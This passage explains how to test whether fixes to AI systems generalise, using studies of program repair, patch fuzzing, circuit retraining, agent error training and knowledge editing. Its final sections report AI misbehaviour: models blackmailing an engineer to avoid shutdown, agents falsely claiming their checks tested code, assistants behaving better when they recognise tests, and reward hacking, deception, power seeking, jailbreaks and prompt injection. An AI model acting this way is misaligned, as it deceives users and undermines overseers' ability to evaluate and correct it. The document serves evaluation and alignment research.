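Computer programs offer a relation of this kind, since renaming a program's variables and functions doesn't change what the program does. A system that can repair a bug should still be able to repair it after the renaming. *BloomAPR* (Ma, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two AI repair systems, ChatRepair and CigaR, on 217 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of errors in Java programs. A 2026 revision of the study ran each system on six language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to recent ones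 such as Qwen3.5-Plus.

With the original names, the twelve combinations produced a patch that passed the tests for 54% to 83% of the bugs. Every combination did worse with new names, and the range fell to 22% to 58%. On one bug, both systems running on GPT-3.5 kept writing the same patch as before, including function names that no longer existed in the program. GPT-3.5 could reproduce the published fix for that bug from little more than the bug's identification number, so it had probably seen the fix in training and had in effect learned a correction that worked only when the bug was repeated exactly.

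A smaller trial in the same study shows how easily this kind of comparison can exaggerate the effect of a change. Ma and colleagues took three bugs that all twelve combinations had repaired, then added or removed comments, which don't affect how a program runs. In 70 of 144 runs, the systems no longer produced a working patch, though one bug accounted for 43 of those failures. The researchers had also picked the bugs because every system had repaired them, and some of those successes were probably lucky. They did not rerun the original bugs alongside the variants, so it is unclear how many runs would have failed without any change to the comments.

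### The same cause in a new setting

A tester can have a language model rewrite a case about currencies as one about timesheets or stock databases. The instruction might be to write a task on another subject in which someone has to add amounts in different units. This produces far more variety than a template, but a feature of the case stays fixed only if the instruction specifies it and a later check enforces it.

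BloomAPR includes two kinds of rewritten case. For the first, a language model writes a short new program with a similar bug. For the second, the researchers search open-source projects for code that resembles the repaired original. A language model then puts a bug with the same root cause into that code and writes tests for it. For example, one original bug came from a failure to handle numbers in scientific notation, such as "1e0". Its variants are in other programs, but the same text triggers them.

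Ma and colleagues later repeated the study on 190 Python bugs from another benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. They used a different repair system, SWE-agent, with three models. The table gives the range of results across the combinations of system and model. A bug counts as repaired if the patched program passes its tests.

| Version of the bug | Java bugs repaired | Python bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54–83% | 32–61% |
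| Same program, new names | 22–58% | 24–55% |
| Short new program, similar bug | 72–94% | 88–96% |
| Short new program, same root cause but different faulty code | 72–94% | Not tested |
| Real project, same root cause | 3–23% | 58–72% |

The Java results seem to show that distance matters a lot. The systems repaired most of the bugs in short programs but very few in real projects, even though the root causes were the same. They were also much less consistent in real projects. When Ma and colleagues made five short programs for each bug, the systems repaired all five for 39% to 81% of the bugs and none of the five for at most 5%. Ma and colleagues also tested 261 variants in real projects, with one to five variants for each of 104 bugs. The systems repaired every variant for 3% to 35% of these bugs and none for 30% to 74%.

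However, distance from the original can't be the whole explanation. The short programs are further from the originals than the renamed versions are, yet the systems repaired more of them than of the originals, because short programs with few dependencies are easier to repair. In Python, the repair rates for bugs in other real projects were far higher than in Java, and generally higher than for the original Python bugs. Ma and colleagues suggest that the difference from Java may arise because SWE-agent can read a whole project, while ChatRepair and CigaR work from extracts. If so, missing context may explain much of the drop in Java, rather than a failure to recognise the cause.

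The exact Java percentages deserve some caution too. A bug with only one variant counts as fully repaired if the system repairs that variant, which inflates the share of bugs with every variant repaired. The two tests also can't have used the same cases and runs, because the best combination repaired every variant for 35% of the bugs, but no combination repaired more than 23% in the main test, which used one variant per bug.

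Ma and colleagues propose, but haven't run, a cleaner comparison that would put several different-looking bugs with one root cause into the same project. The surroundings would then stay constant while the form of the bug changed. Nobody corrected the systems between the original bugs and the variants, so BloomAPR measures how well existing ability carries over, not how much a particular fix achieves. Realistic variants are also expensive. The whole project took more than six months and cost over $42,800.

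### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is an automatic search for inputs that make a program fail. A fuzzer makes many small changes to an input, runs the program on each version, and uses the results to decide what to try next. If it starts from an input known to cause a crash and keeps only the versions that still cause one, it can find many other inputs that trigger the same defect. However, some of the versions it keeps may crash the program for a different reason.

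In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) used fuzzing to test patches for 178 security flaws in C and C++ programs. They compared their own repair system, Kumushi, with three others, all running on GPT-5.2. A patch first had to stop the reported crash and pass the project's existing tests. A fuzzer then spent 12 hours looking for variants of the original crashing input that still crashed the patched program.

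| Tool | Patches that stopped the reported crash | Of these, failed on a fuzzed variant | Failures as a share of all 178 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 154 | 26 (16.9%) | 14.6% |
| Codex | 174 | 21 (12.1%) | 11.8% |
| Kumushi | 175 | 23 (13.1%) | 12.9% |

The fourth tool, LoopRepair, produced only five patches, one of which failed. For the other three tools, about one in eight to one in six patches would have looked successful if tested only on the original case and the regression tests.

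The true shares could be lower because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a fuzzer sometimes triggers a different bug that the patch was never meant to fix. They could also be higher, because a patch can survive 12 hours of fuzzing and still leave the defect in place. Security researchers reviewed the patches from Codex and Kumushi that had passed every automatic check, without knowing which tool had produced each one. They judged that 34 of the 153 patches from Codex (22%) and 23 of the 152 from Kumushi (15%) suppressed the crash without repairing its cause.

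In one such case, a malformed audio file could make a decoding loop write past the end of its memory. Codex added checks to the writes inside the loop, whereas Kumushi made the program reject the file when it first read the header. Both patches passed the fuzzing, but the reviewers judged that only Kumushi's fixed the root cause. Such judgements are open to dispute. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% of the Codex patches and 86% of the Kumushi patches, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

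Fuzzing works only if failures can be detected automatically. A crash is easy to detect, but a wrong expense total looks like any other number. To fuzz the expenses assistant, a developer would need a separate program that calculates the correct total for every combination of receipts the fuzzer generates. That is practical for sums but not for advice on which hotel to book, for example.

### Variants that are harder for another reason

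An assistant may fail a far variant for reasons unrelated to the error under test. Suppose it got 8 of 20 timesheets wrong before the fix and 7 wrong after. The rule may not extend to time, or the assistant may be misreading the rows because the timesheets have a confusing layout.

A twin without the trigger, like those used to test an explanation, would show this. Here, the twin would be the same timesheets with every duration already in minutes. If the assistant still gets 6 of 20 wrong, the timesheets are a poor test of the rule. If it gets all 20 right, the rule is too narrow. BloomAPR lacks such a control. Putting unrelated bugs into the same real projects would have shown how much harder any repair is in those projects.

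A variant can also be too easy. In BloomAPR, the systems repaired more of the short programs than of the original bugs, so testing on the short programs alone would have overstated the systems' ability. A low baseline incidence would be a sign that a set of variants is too easy.

### Variants that lose the cause

A rewritten case can look right but no longer contain the problem. A language model might turn the timesheet into "Convert 3 hours to minutes, then add 45", which gives away the missing step. Or it might add a spreadsheet column with every amount already in dollars. An assistant with no rule will pass either test, and the tester may credit the fix for a result it didn't cause.

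The control is to try each case on one solver known to make the error and one known not to. For the units rule, the faulty solver can be a short program that adds the numbers as written, which has to get every variant wrong. A program that converts the units first has to get every variant right. BloomAPR applies the same idea to its bugs in real projects, where the new tests have to fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected code. ProbeAgent's trial runs use a reference solution and an agent that does nothing. They check less, because an idle agent fails whether or not the task contains the trigger.

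Fuzzed variants need a similar check. Liu and colleagues set aside variants whose crash differs from the original in type or in where it happens in the code. This will discard some genuine variants, because one defect can cause crashes in several places. It can also let through variants that trigger a different defect in the same place. If a trusted repair exists, a better control is to run each variant on the repaired program, since any that still crashes it must have another cause.

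### Generators with the same blind spots

If the model under test also writes the variants, the set may look varied but will probably leave out the cases where the model is weakest. Asked for sums with mixed units, it may offer currencies, hours and kilograms but never boxes and loose pens, because it doesn't treat those as different units. The fix can then pass without being tested on such cases. The model may also supply wrong answers for the variants and so mark its own mistakes as correct.

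Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not one of the models they tested, to write the short Java programs. However, models from different companies learn from much the same text and may leave out the same kinds of cases. A stronger control is to collect some cases from elsewhere, such as old support tickets or people who work with stock and timesheets, and compare the error rates. If the assistant errs on 5% of the model-written cases and 30% of the others, the model-written cases lack something that causes errors.

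The answer checks can also miss bad patches. One of BloomAPR's short programs splits up a typed command and picks out references to stored settings, such as `$HOME`. Its only test was the input `$HOME` by itself. One patch passed that test but handled longer commands, such as `echo $HOME/bin`, differently from the reference solution. To see how common this was, Ma and colleagues inspected the results for 50 of the bugs by hand. On average, the systems produced a valid repair for 43.5% of these bugs, but a patch that passed the tests for 87.6% of the full set of 217. The gap is only approximate, because the samples differ and a single person judged each patch, but it is large enough to make the high scores on short programs doubtful.

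### Cases that leak into the fix

A hidden case can influence a fix without anyone copying it. Whoever writes the rule may hear that "the one with the cables failed", or an assistant with a memory may save notes while taking the test and use them the next time. A model that drafts rules may also include details from the cases it has seen, as PRECEPT's model often did. Searching the fix for names and numbers from the test set catches the most obvious leaks.

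Systems that learn from one case to the next need stricter separation between cases. ContraFix stores lessons from earlier repairs and consults them during later ones. For each repair, Liu and colleagues therefore exclude lessons about the same vulnerability and lessons from vulnerabilities that became public later. They add the lessons from a case only after the system has finished repairing it.

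Other leaks are harder to see because they involve the method rather than individual cases. Liu and colleagues wrote ContraFix's initial instructions for altering inputs after looking at the types of failure in SEC-Bench, one of the two benchmarks on which they then tested it. Kumushi uses a fuzzer to help find the faulty code, and Wang and colleagues tested its patches with the same fuzzer, starting input and 12-hour limit. Kumushi may therefore have already analysed some of the test variants. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, given that Codex did about as well on the fuzzed variants without such access.

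A variant also stops being an independent test once a system uses it to accept its own fix. ContraFix accepts a patch only if the patch stops both the original crash and the variants that ContraFix itself found. It repaired 92% of the SEC-Bench flaws according to the benchmark's own tests, but a closer audit judged only 58.2% of the passing patches correct. The figure for the strongest competing system was 31.3%, so the variants may well have helped, but passing them did not guarantee a correct repair.

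Future models may learn the answers to a published test set in training. Honarvar and colleagues wrote their questions from scratch and kept them offline until they had run the experiments. The questions are now public, so anyone using the templates to test a newer model should at least fill in new values.

The most general way to control for leaks is to test on fresh cases. Once the fix is final, someone who hasn't seen it writes new cases from the same recipes, and the tester runs both the new cases and the old hidden ones with and without the fix. If the retention gain is 30 points on the old cases and 10 on the new, and the difference is too large to be luck, the fix is probably tuned to the old cases. The new cases may instead be harder, but then the assistant should also do worse on them without the fix.

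## Fixes made by retraining or editing the model

A company that controls the expenses assistant's model can put the correction into the model's weights instead of relying on a written rule, which the assistant may fail to look up or follow. The correction then takes up no room in the context. But a weight change applies to every user and every task, with no written limits on its scope, and the company can only find out what it has changed by testing.

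To fine-tune a model on corrected examples, the developer trains it on questions paired with the right responses, adjusting its weights to make each token of those responses more probable. If all the examples are about dinners and taxis, the model may learn to convert currency only when it sees a euro sign. It is more likely to learn the general step if the examples vary in everything except the cause and include some near misses. Other tasks depend on the same weights, so training on a narrow set can make the model worse at them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

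In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. A common method weights each attempt by its advantage:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Suppose one of four attempts converts the euros and scores 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Any method that works earns the score, so varied tasks favour a general method. But the model also learns anything else that earns a good score. If the scorer only checks for mixed units, the model may learn to refuse every sum.

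A direct edit changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer to one prompt. It changes the answer to another prompt only if the model uses the same weights there, and it can disturb unrelated answers that depend on those weights. Edits are better for correcting single facts than for adding a missing step such as conversion, which has no single answer to replace.

### Retraining a small part of the network

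Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, fine-tune only the part of a model that they link to an error. They tested this on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small open models. Each layer of these models contains large tables of weights, and each row of a table produces one number. The search covers the rows in the feed-forward part of each layer, about a million in either model, and has five steps:

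1. The researchers collect questions that the model gets wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro corrects each response with as few changes as possible. In one response, the model took $20 off a $200 leaf blower instead of 20%, so Gemini changed that calculation and the total. The researchers also keep a set of responses that the model got right.
2. They freeze the weights and give each row a switch. An optimiser then turns off rows so that the corrected responses become more probable and the responses that were already right stay probable.
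3. With those rows off, the model writes four responses to each question. Reinforcement learning adjusts the switches according to whether the answers are right and how another model rates the reasoning.
4. The researchers turn rows back on wherever this hardly affects accuracy. The rows that stay off form what the paper calls an error circuit.
5. They turn the whole circuit back on and train only its rows on the corrected responses.

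To see whether a circuit affects more than one problem, the researchers made five sets of 100 arithmetic problems for each model. Each set started from one failure, from which Gemini wrote variants with the same sequence of calculations but different names, places, numbers and stories. The researchers used four fifths of each set for repair and the rest for testing. Gemini then reworded every problem without changing its numbers or answer, and the researchers tried the original circuit on the reworded problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before the search and with the circuit switched off.

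| Model | Kind of problem | Original wording: before | Circuit off | New wording: before | Same circuit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Working back from a misleading premise | 2% | 93% | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | Tracking a changing quantity | 1% | 91% | 17% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | Average without the lowest value | 4% | 94% | 3% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adding up shrinking groups | 2% | 76% | 1% | 18% |
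| Qwen3-8B | Working back from a multiplied increase | 0% | 91% | 0% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distance from a cumulative target | 1% | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scale conversion | 36% | 92% | 35% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Percentage risk | 6% | 95% | 26% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unit price and total cost | 31% | 95% | 42% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fees and change | 24% | 94% | 15% | 75% |

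The scores for the original wording include the 80 problems in each set that the researchers used for repair, so a circuit that solved only those could still reach 80%. In the nine sets with scores of 91% or more, the model must have solved at least 11 of the 20 unseen problems, so the effect extends to new numbers and stories. The 76% score doesn't show this, because the model could have reached it without solving any unseen problems.

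Qwen3-8B lost most of its improvement when the problems were reworded. With the circuits turned off, it solved 89% of the original problems on average but only 25% of the reworded ones, up from 10%. Llama improved from 29% to 75% on the reworded problems. The rewording was a mild test, since every problem kept its numbers and answer. Qwen's circuits seem to depend heavily on how a problem is phrased, while Llama's seem to have more to do with the calculation. When the researchers repeated the search on two reworded sets per model, turning off the new circuits raised accuracy to between 94% and 96%.

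The choice of rows matters. On two sets per model, the researchers ran the same optimisation on ten random selections of the same number of rows. These averaged at most 13.5%, compared with at least 90% for the circuits. But a set may still contain several different mistakes, because the model could have gone wrong at different steps even though Gemini checked that the variants needed the same solution.

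The figures in the table come from switching rows off, not from the retrained model. To test retraining, the researchers repaired a mixture of failures from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and then tested the model on GSM8K's separate test questions. They compared the result with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Test | Qwen3-8B: before | LoRA | RESCUE | Llama-3.1-8B: before | LoRA | RESCUE |
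|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New GSM8K problems | 80% | 88% | 91% | 73% | 50% | 77% |
| Average of eight other benchmarks | 66.6% | 66.8% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic, one of the eight | 98% | 94% | 97% | 73% | 38% | 68% |

After ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, Llama solved fewer school maths problems than before. Its accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems fell from 48% to 29%, compared with 47% after RESCUE. But LoRA's settings may have been unsuitable, given how much worse it made the model at the task in the training examples. A better-tuned LoRA might have come closer to RESCUE.

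On medical exam questions, the repair hardly improved accuracy beyond the repair sets. Accuracy on those sets, which again include the training questions, rose from 3% to 78.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 81% for Llama. But on the public test from the same source, MedMCQA, Qwen's accuracy rose from 59% to 60%, and Llama's stayed at 59%. The failures varied, and many probably came from separate gaps in knowledge. If so, learning one answer would help the model little with other questions.

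Medical repair also raised Qwen's score on GSM8K from 80% to 86%, a gain more than half as large as the one from maths repair. Corrections to medical answers are unlikely to have fixed mistakes in arithmetic. They may have trained the model to reason briefly and finish with a clearly marked answer, which would help on any benchmark whose scoring relies on one. Some of the gain from maths repair could have the same cause.

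When Liu and colleagues repaired the five sets of arithmetic problems one after another, the earlier repairs mostly lasted. After the fifth, average accuracy across the sets was 90.8% for Qwen and 92.6% for Llama, and no set had lost more than 8 points since its repair. Qwen's average on the eight other benchmarks fell by 0.4 points, while Llama's fell by 2 points and its MATH-500 score dropped from 48% to 42%. Qwen's GSM8K score stayed at 80%, so the repairs evidently didn't make it better at school maths in general, though the five kinds of problem may be rare in GSM8K.

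### Training against recurring agent errors

Before training against a type of error, a developer has to decide which errors belong to it. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a terminal agent, which carries out tasks by typing commands into a command line. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-4B, another small open model, on 2,017 practice tasks. A larger model flagged steps that made failure more likely, then supplied corrected ones so the run could continue and reveal later errors. It flagged 12,746 steps, and Claude Opus 5 sorted them into types.

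Claude's instructions set two tests for a type of error. The transfer test is whether an agent that learned to avoid the error in half of the examples would also avoid it in the other half. The frequency test is whether the error is common enough to be worth fixing. The instructions give an example of each outcome.

| Proposed type | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running a tool on input it can't accept | Too broad | Each case needs a separate fact about a separate tool |
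| Repeating a failed command unchanged | Suitable | One habit, checking whether anything has changed, prevents it |
| Using a certificate command on a public key | Too narrow | The lesson would carry over, but the error almost never occurs |

For the expenses assistant, "gets totals wrong" would be too broad a type, and "adds euros to dollars on restaurant bills" would be too narrow. The first is too broad because arithmetic mistakes and missing currency conversions need different fixes. Claude's instructions also tell it to keep tool and file names out of the names of types, and to write definitions that someone can check against a single example with a yes or no. The instructions note that Claude can only guess whether a type will pass the transfer test, because finding out requires training a model.

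Eight types each accounted for at least 1% of the flagged steps. Together they covered 52.1% of the flagged steps, and at least one of them occurred in 75.4% of the tasks. In the most common type, "Makes false claims about tests", the agent runs a check that doesn't test what the agent says it tests. The flagged steps outside these eight types mostly involved a detail of one task, such as reading the bytes of a sound file in the wrong order.

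MiRL starts each training attempt just before one of these errors. An agent that started from the beginning would spend most of its time on steps it already gets right, and might never reach the same situation. To recreate the situation, the researchers rerun the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the task and discard the case if any output differs. This left 219 of 640 starting points, from 189 tasks. The agent makes 16 attempts from each. An attempt scores 1 if the finished work passes the task's tests and a judge model finds that the agent avoided the named error in its next five steps, and 0 otherwise.

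Using both conditions prevents the training from rewarding bad habits that happen to do no harm. For example, an agent that submits its work without checking it still passes the tests whenever its first try is right, so a score based only on the tests would reinforce the habit. But with the stricter score, all 16 attempts scored 0 in 42.2% of the groups, and the agent learned nothing from those groups.

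Tian and colleagues tested whether four types of error came back after training. For each type, they made 16 attempts from each of 20 new starting points, and they ran the untrained model on the same starting points for comparison. Recurrence fell by an average of 43% or 57%, depending on the judge. According to the judge used in training, false claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% of attempts, or 18.6 points. The drop was 18.1 points with a different judge, so the agent probably hadn't just learned to score well with the first one. The untrained model seldom printed binary files as text, and the rate stayed at about 5% of attempts after training.

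These results amount to a transfer test for the four types, three of which passed. The new starting points weren't in the training data, but the paper doesn't say whether they came from new tasks.

Training on test results alone worked less well. TMax-4B, which others trained from the same model on a pool of 14,600 tasks, still made false claims about tests in 22.5% of attempts. It also printed binary files about five times as often as the untrained model.

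On held-out tasks, the gains were clear on one benchmark and uncertain on the other. The MiRL agent scored 51.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, compared with 47.4% for TMax-4B and 43.4% for a model trained on 189 random tasks using only test results as the score. The researchers had used this benchmark to choose which saved version of each model to test, so the absolute scores are probably a little high. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, MiRL averaged 21.1% over 16 runs and TMax-4B averaged 20.2%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

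Both the starting points and the judge's verdict contributed to the result. When the agent started each of the 189 selected tasks from the beginning and was scored by the tests alone, it reached 37.4% on Terminal-Bench Lite after training. Starting just before the errors raised this to 45.3%, and adding the judge's verdict raised it to 51.8%. Training on a wider variety of tasks also helped, though the gains shrank as the number of tasks grew. With the same number of training steps, the agent scored 42.0% with a quarter of the 189 tasks, 48.0% with half of them and 52.4% with twice the original number.

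The effect on untrained error types is unknown, because all four types the researchers measured were among the eight in training. The benchmark scores don't show this effect either, since an agent that makes fewer of the trained errors will complete more tasks even if it makes the others as often as before. A direct test would leave one type out of training and measure how often it occurs before and after training. The evaluation covers only command-line tasks, so any damage to other abilities is also unknown. The results come from one model, with one training run per method.

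### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing has a longer record than either of these methods. An edit might change a model's answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" to Horacio Coppola while leaving nearly all the weights unchanged. In 2023, two groups tested whether such edits also changed answers that depend on the edited fact. In *MQuAKE*, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues asked edited models questions that combined the new fact with others. For example, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. The models usually gave the new fact correctly but did badly on the combined questions. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues found similar failures. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best in their tests.

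Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the edits were reliable even for the original question. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, they tried to correct models' wrong answers to ordinary quiz questions with six editing methods. Earlier evaluations had reported success rates of about 96%, but the average success rate was 38.5% when an edited Llama 2 model answered normally.

Much of the difference came from a scoring practice called teacher forcing. A model normally writes an answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens it has already written. In teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one mistake can't lead to another. Suppose a model picks each token of a four-token answer correctly 90% of the time when the earlier tokens are correct. Scoring each token under teacher forcing gives 90%, but the model would write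 the whole answer correctly only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

The older evaluations also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors after that point. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". With the cut-off, the first two words would count as a correct answer. In one comparison, a fine-tuning method scored 100% with the cut-off and 20% without it. The gap was smaller, 75% against 53%, when the prompt included instructions for the task. In some of these failures, the model repeated the right answer over and over, so the edit had changed the fact but left the model unable to finish its answer properly.

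Across three models, the edits worked for 38.9% of the original questions and 35.1% of the paraphrased ones. Making many edits in a row lowered success much more, to an average of 9.3% after 1,000 edits made one at a time. Fine-tuning still produced right answers to 40.5% of the corrected questions, but it scored only 9% on a test of unrelated knowledge, where 100% means no damage. GRACE, which stores its edits in an added module, scored 100% on that test but produced right answers to only about 2% of the corrected questions.

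Yang and colleagues left out questions about what follows from an edit, so their study doesn't show whether newer methods have solved the problem found in 2023. The models were also small and are now old. But the scoring problem persists. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) says some evaluations still use teacher forcing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that methods that do well under teacher forcing often do much worse when the model writes freely after large weight changes, and makes free writing a core part of its tests.

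### The same examples in context and in training

Examples of a correction can go into the context or into the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either through fine-tuning or in the context, then asked it questions whose answers followed from that information.

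In one test, the model was given descriptions of fictional celebrities with the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and then had to choose which of four names matched a description. When the descriptions were in its context, it was right nearly every time. When it had been fine-tuned on them instead, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had come after descriptions in its training data, whatever the question was.

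The gap between fine-tuning and learning from context was smaller in other tests. In one, which used a large, connected set of facts about invented animals and objects, fine-tuning led to some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Learning from context was still better overall, but neither method did well on categories about which the model had learned only one fact. The test most like learning a missing step, such as unit conversion, was a preliminary one that used an invented procedure similar to calculus. Learning from context did better there too, especially with few examples.

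Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers first had a model write out what followed from the material and added this to the training data. It then often matched or beat learning from context. A developer correcting the expenses assistant could do the same by having a model apply the units rule to timesheets, cables and boxes of pens, checking the answers, and training on those cases as well as the original receipts.

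These results are for one old model, tested on multiple-choice questions that were mostly about facts. Guo and colleagues' experiment with security repairs showed that a model can also fail to generalise from an example in its context.

### Comparing retraining with a written rule

A fair comparison would start with one model and one set of corrected cases. One team would write a rule from those cases and another would use them to retrain the model. Neither would see the test cases, and both would have the same budget for revisions. For the expenses assistant, the tester would then run five versions on the same hidden cases:

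- the original model with no fix;
- the original model with the written rule;
- the original model with the corrected examples in its context;
- a model retrained on those examples;
- the retrained model with the written rule.

The tester would also retrain another version of the model on correct sums that never mix units. This would show how much of the improvement came from practising the answer format, which is the suspected reason Qwen's maths score rose after medical training. The tester would report the retention gain separately for near and far variants, along with errors on near misses and scores on unrelated tasks. The tester should repeat the retraining several times, because a single run may do well by chance.

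The comparison should also include the cost of each fix. A written rule adds text to every later task, while retraining costs more at the start. MiRL took about 26,200 training attempts and cost roughly $1,960. Writing rules can also be expensive, as it was with PRECEPT.

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues found that stating a single fact in the prompt worked better than editing it into the model. The retraining studies don't show whether a written rule would also work better for missing steps and bad habits, because neither RESCUE nor MiRL includes a version with one. Lampinen and colleagues put the training material in the context, which tests learning from examples but not from a rule. Instructing the terminal agent to make sure that each check runs the code it is supposed to test would have taken almost no effort and might have prevented some of the false claims. But a model with only 4 billion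 parameters might have failed to follow the instruction, which would be a good reason to retrain it.

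## Checking fixes to dishonest or unsafe behaviour

Suppose the expenses assistant sometimes claims to have looked up today's exchange rate when it has used one from memory. The company trains it to stop, then tests it on other claims of this kind, such as having checked a train time or a hotel price. The false claims almost disappear. The assistant may have lost the habit, or it may have become better at recognising the company's tests and still make false claims to people it takes for real users.

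An assistant that recognises a test of honesty can often pass it just by admitting something it already knows. This is less of a worry with the units rule, because an assistant that recognises an arithmetic test still has to know how to convert the units.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistant makes a false claim in 20% of the requests it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. Before training, it recognises 10% of the test cases as tests, so the measured rate is 0.9 × 20% = 18%. If training changes only this recognition rate, raising it to 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.1 × 20% = 2%. The retention gain is 16 points, yet real users get as many false claims as before. Far variants would give the same result if they were just as easy to recognise as tests.

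### Training on near copies of a failed test

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company tried to correct this. They attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned earlier from text, including science fiction about AI.

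The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that closely resembled the tests, using only responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. For a second dataset, they generated responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be transparent and respect rules, then removed those instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the assistant declined. In a third dataset, the assistant instead advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

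| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| Near copies, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to a user, with reasons | 3 million | About 1% |

On these tests, training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about near copies. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on near copies had not reduced misbehaviour on such held-out assessments, and Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in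 situations far from that training, although the two models also differ in other ways.

Reasons clearly helped on the original tests, but they don't fully explain why the advice generalised further, since the larger set of near copies also contained reasons. The change of setting probably mattered too. It wasn't enough on its own, because the advice worked only after Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting may also have improved other parts of the responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

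One explanation for why bare examples work poorly is that they fit too many rules. An assistant that declines to blackmail an engineer could be following "don't coerce people" or "do nothing unusual when an email mentions a shutdown". Anthropic's proposal for "model spec midtraining" starts from this idea, and trains a model on documents about its rules and the reasons for them before showing it examples. Kutasov and colleagues tried something similar with documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

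### Ten failures with several tests each

A developer can also make a narrow fix less likely by requiring any fix to work on several different kinds of test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten kinds of bad behaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents searched for the fixes, and the researchers hid one test for each behaviour from the agents. The study first appeared in August under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

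| Failure | Behaviour to correct | What was new in the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pressure over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Another family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful acts for needless advantage | New games from the same benchmark |
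| Deception | Saying what it knows is false under pressure | Other incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information | Another regulation, from the same benchmark |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | Choices in text adventures |
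| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. They knew which three to five benchmarks counted towards the score but never saw the test questions. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

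gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's performance on general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. This check could miss a drop of about 10 points, and instruction-following fell in all ten reported cases.

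The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents could see, according to Anthropic's summary. On the hidden tests, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This shows that the same method can correct another model, but it is little evidence of how far the fix extends within one model.

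Fixes developed against a single benchmark, by contrast, carried over poorly to others. One team of agents worked only on Open Prompt Injection and closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two other benchmarks for the same failure, its best method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and almost none of their gains carried over to the other jailbreak benchmarks. A fix can evidently succeed on new questions from the benchmark it was developed on without solving the wider problem, so the variety of the tests matters more than the number of questions.

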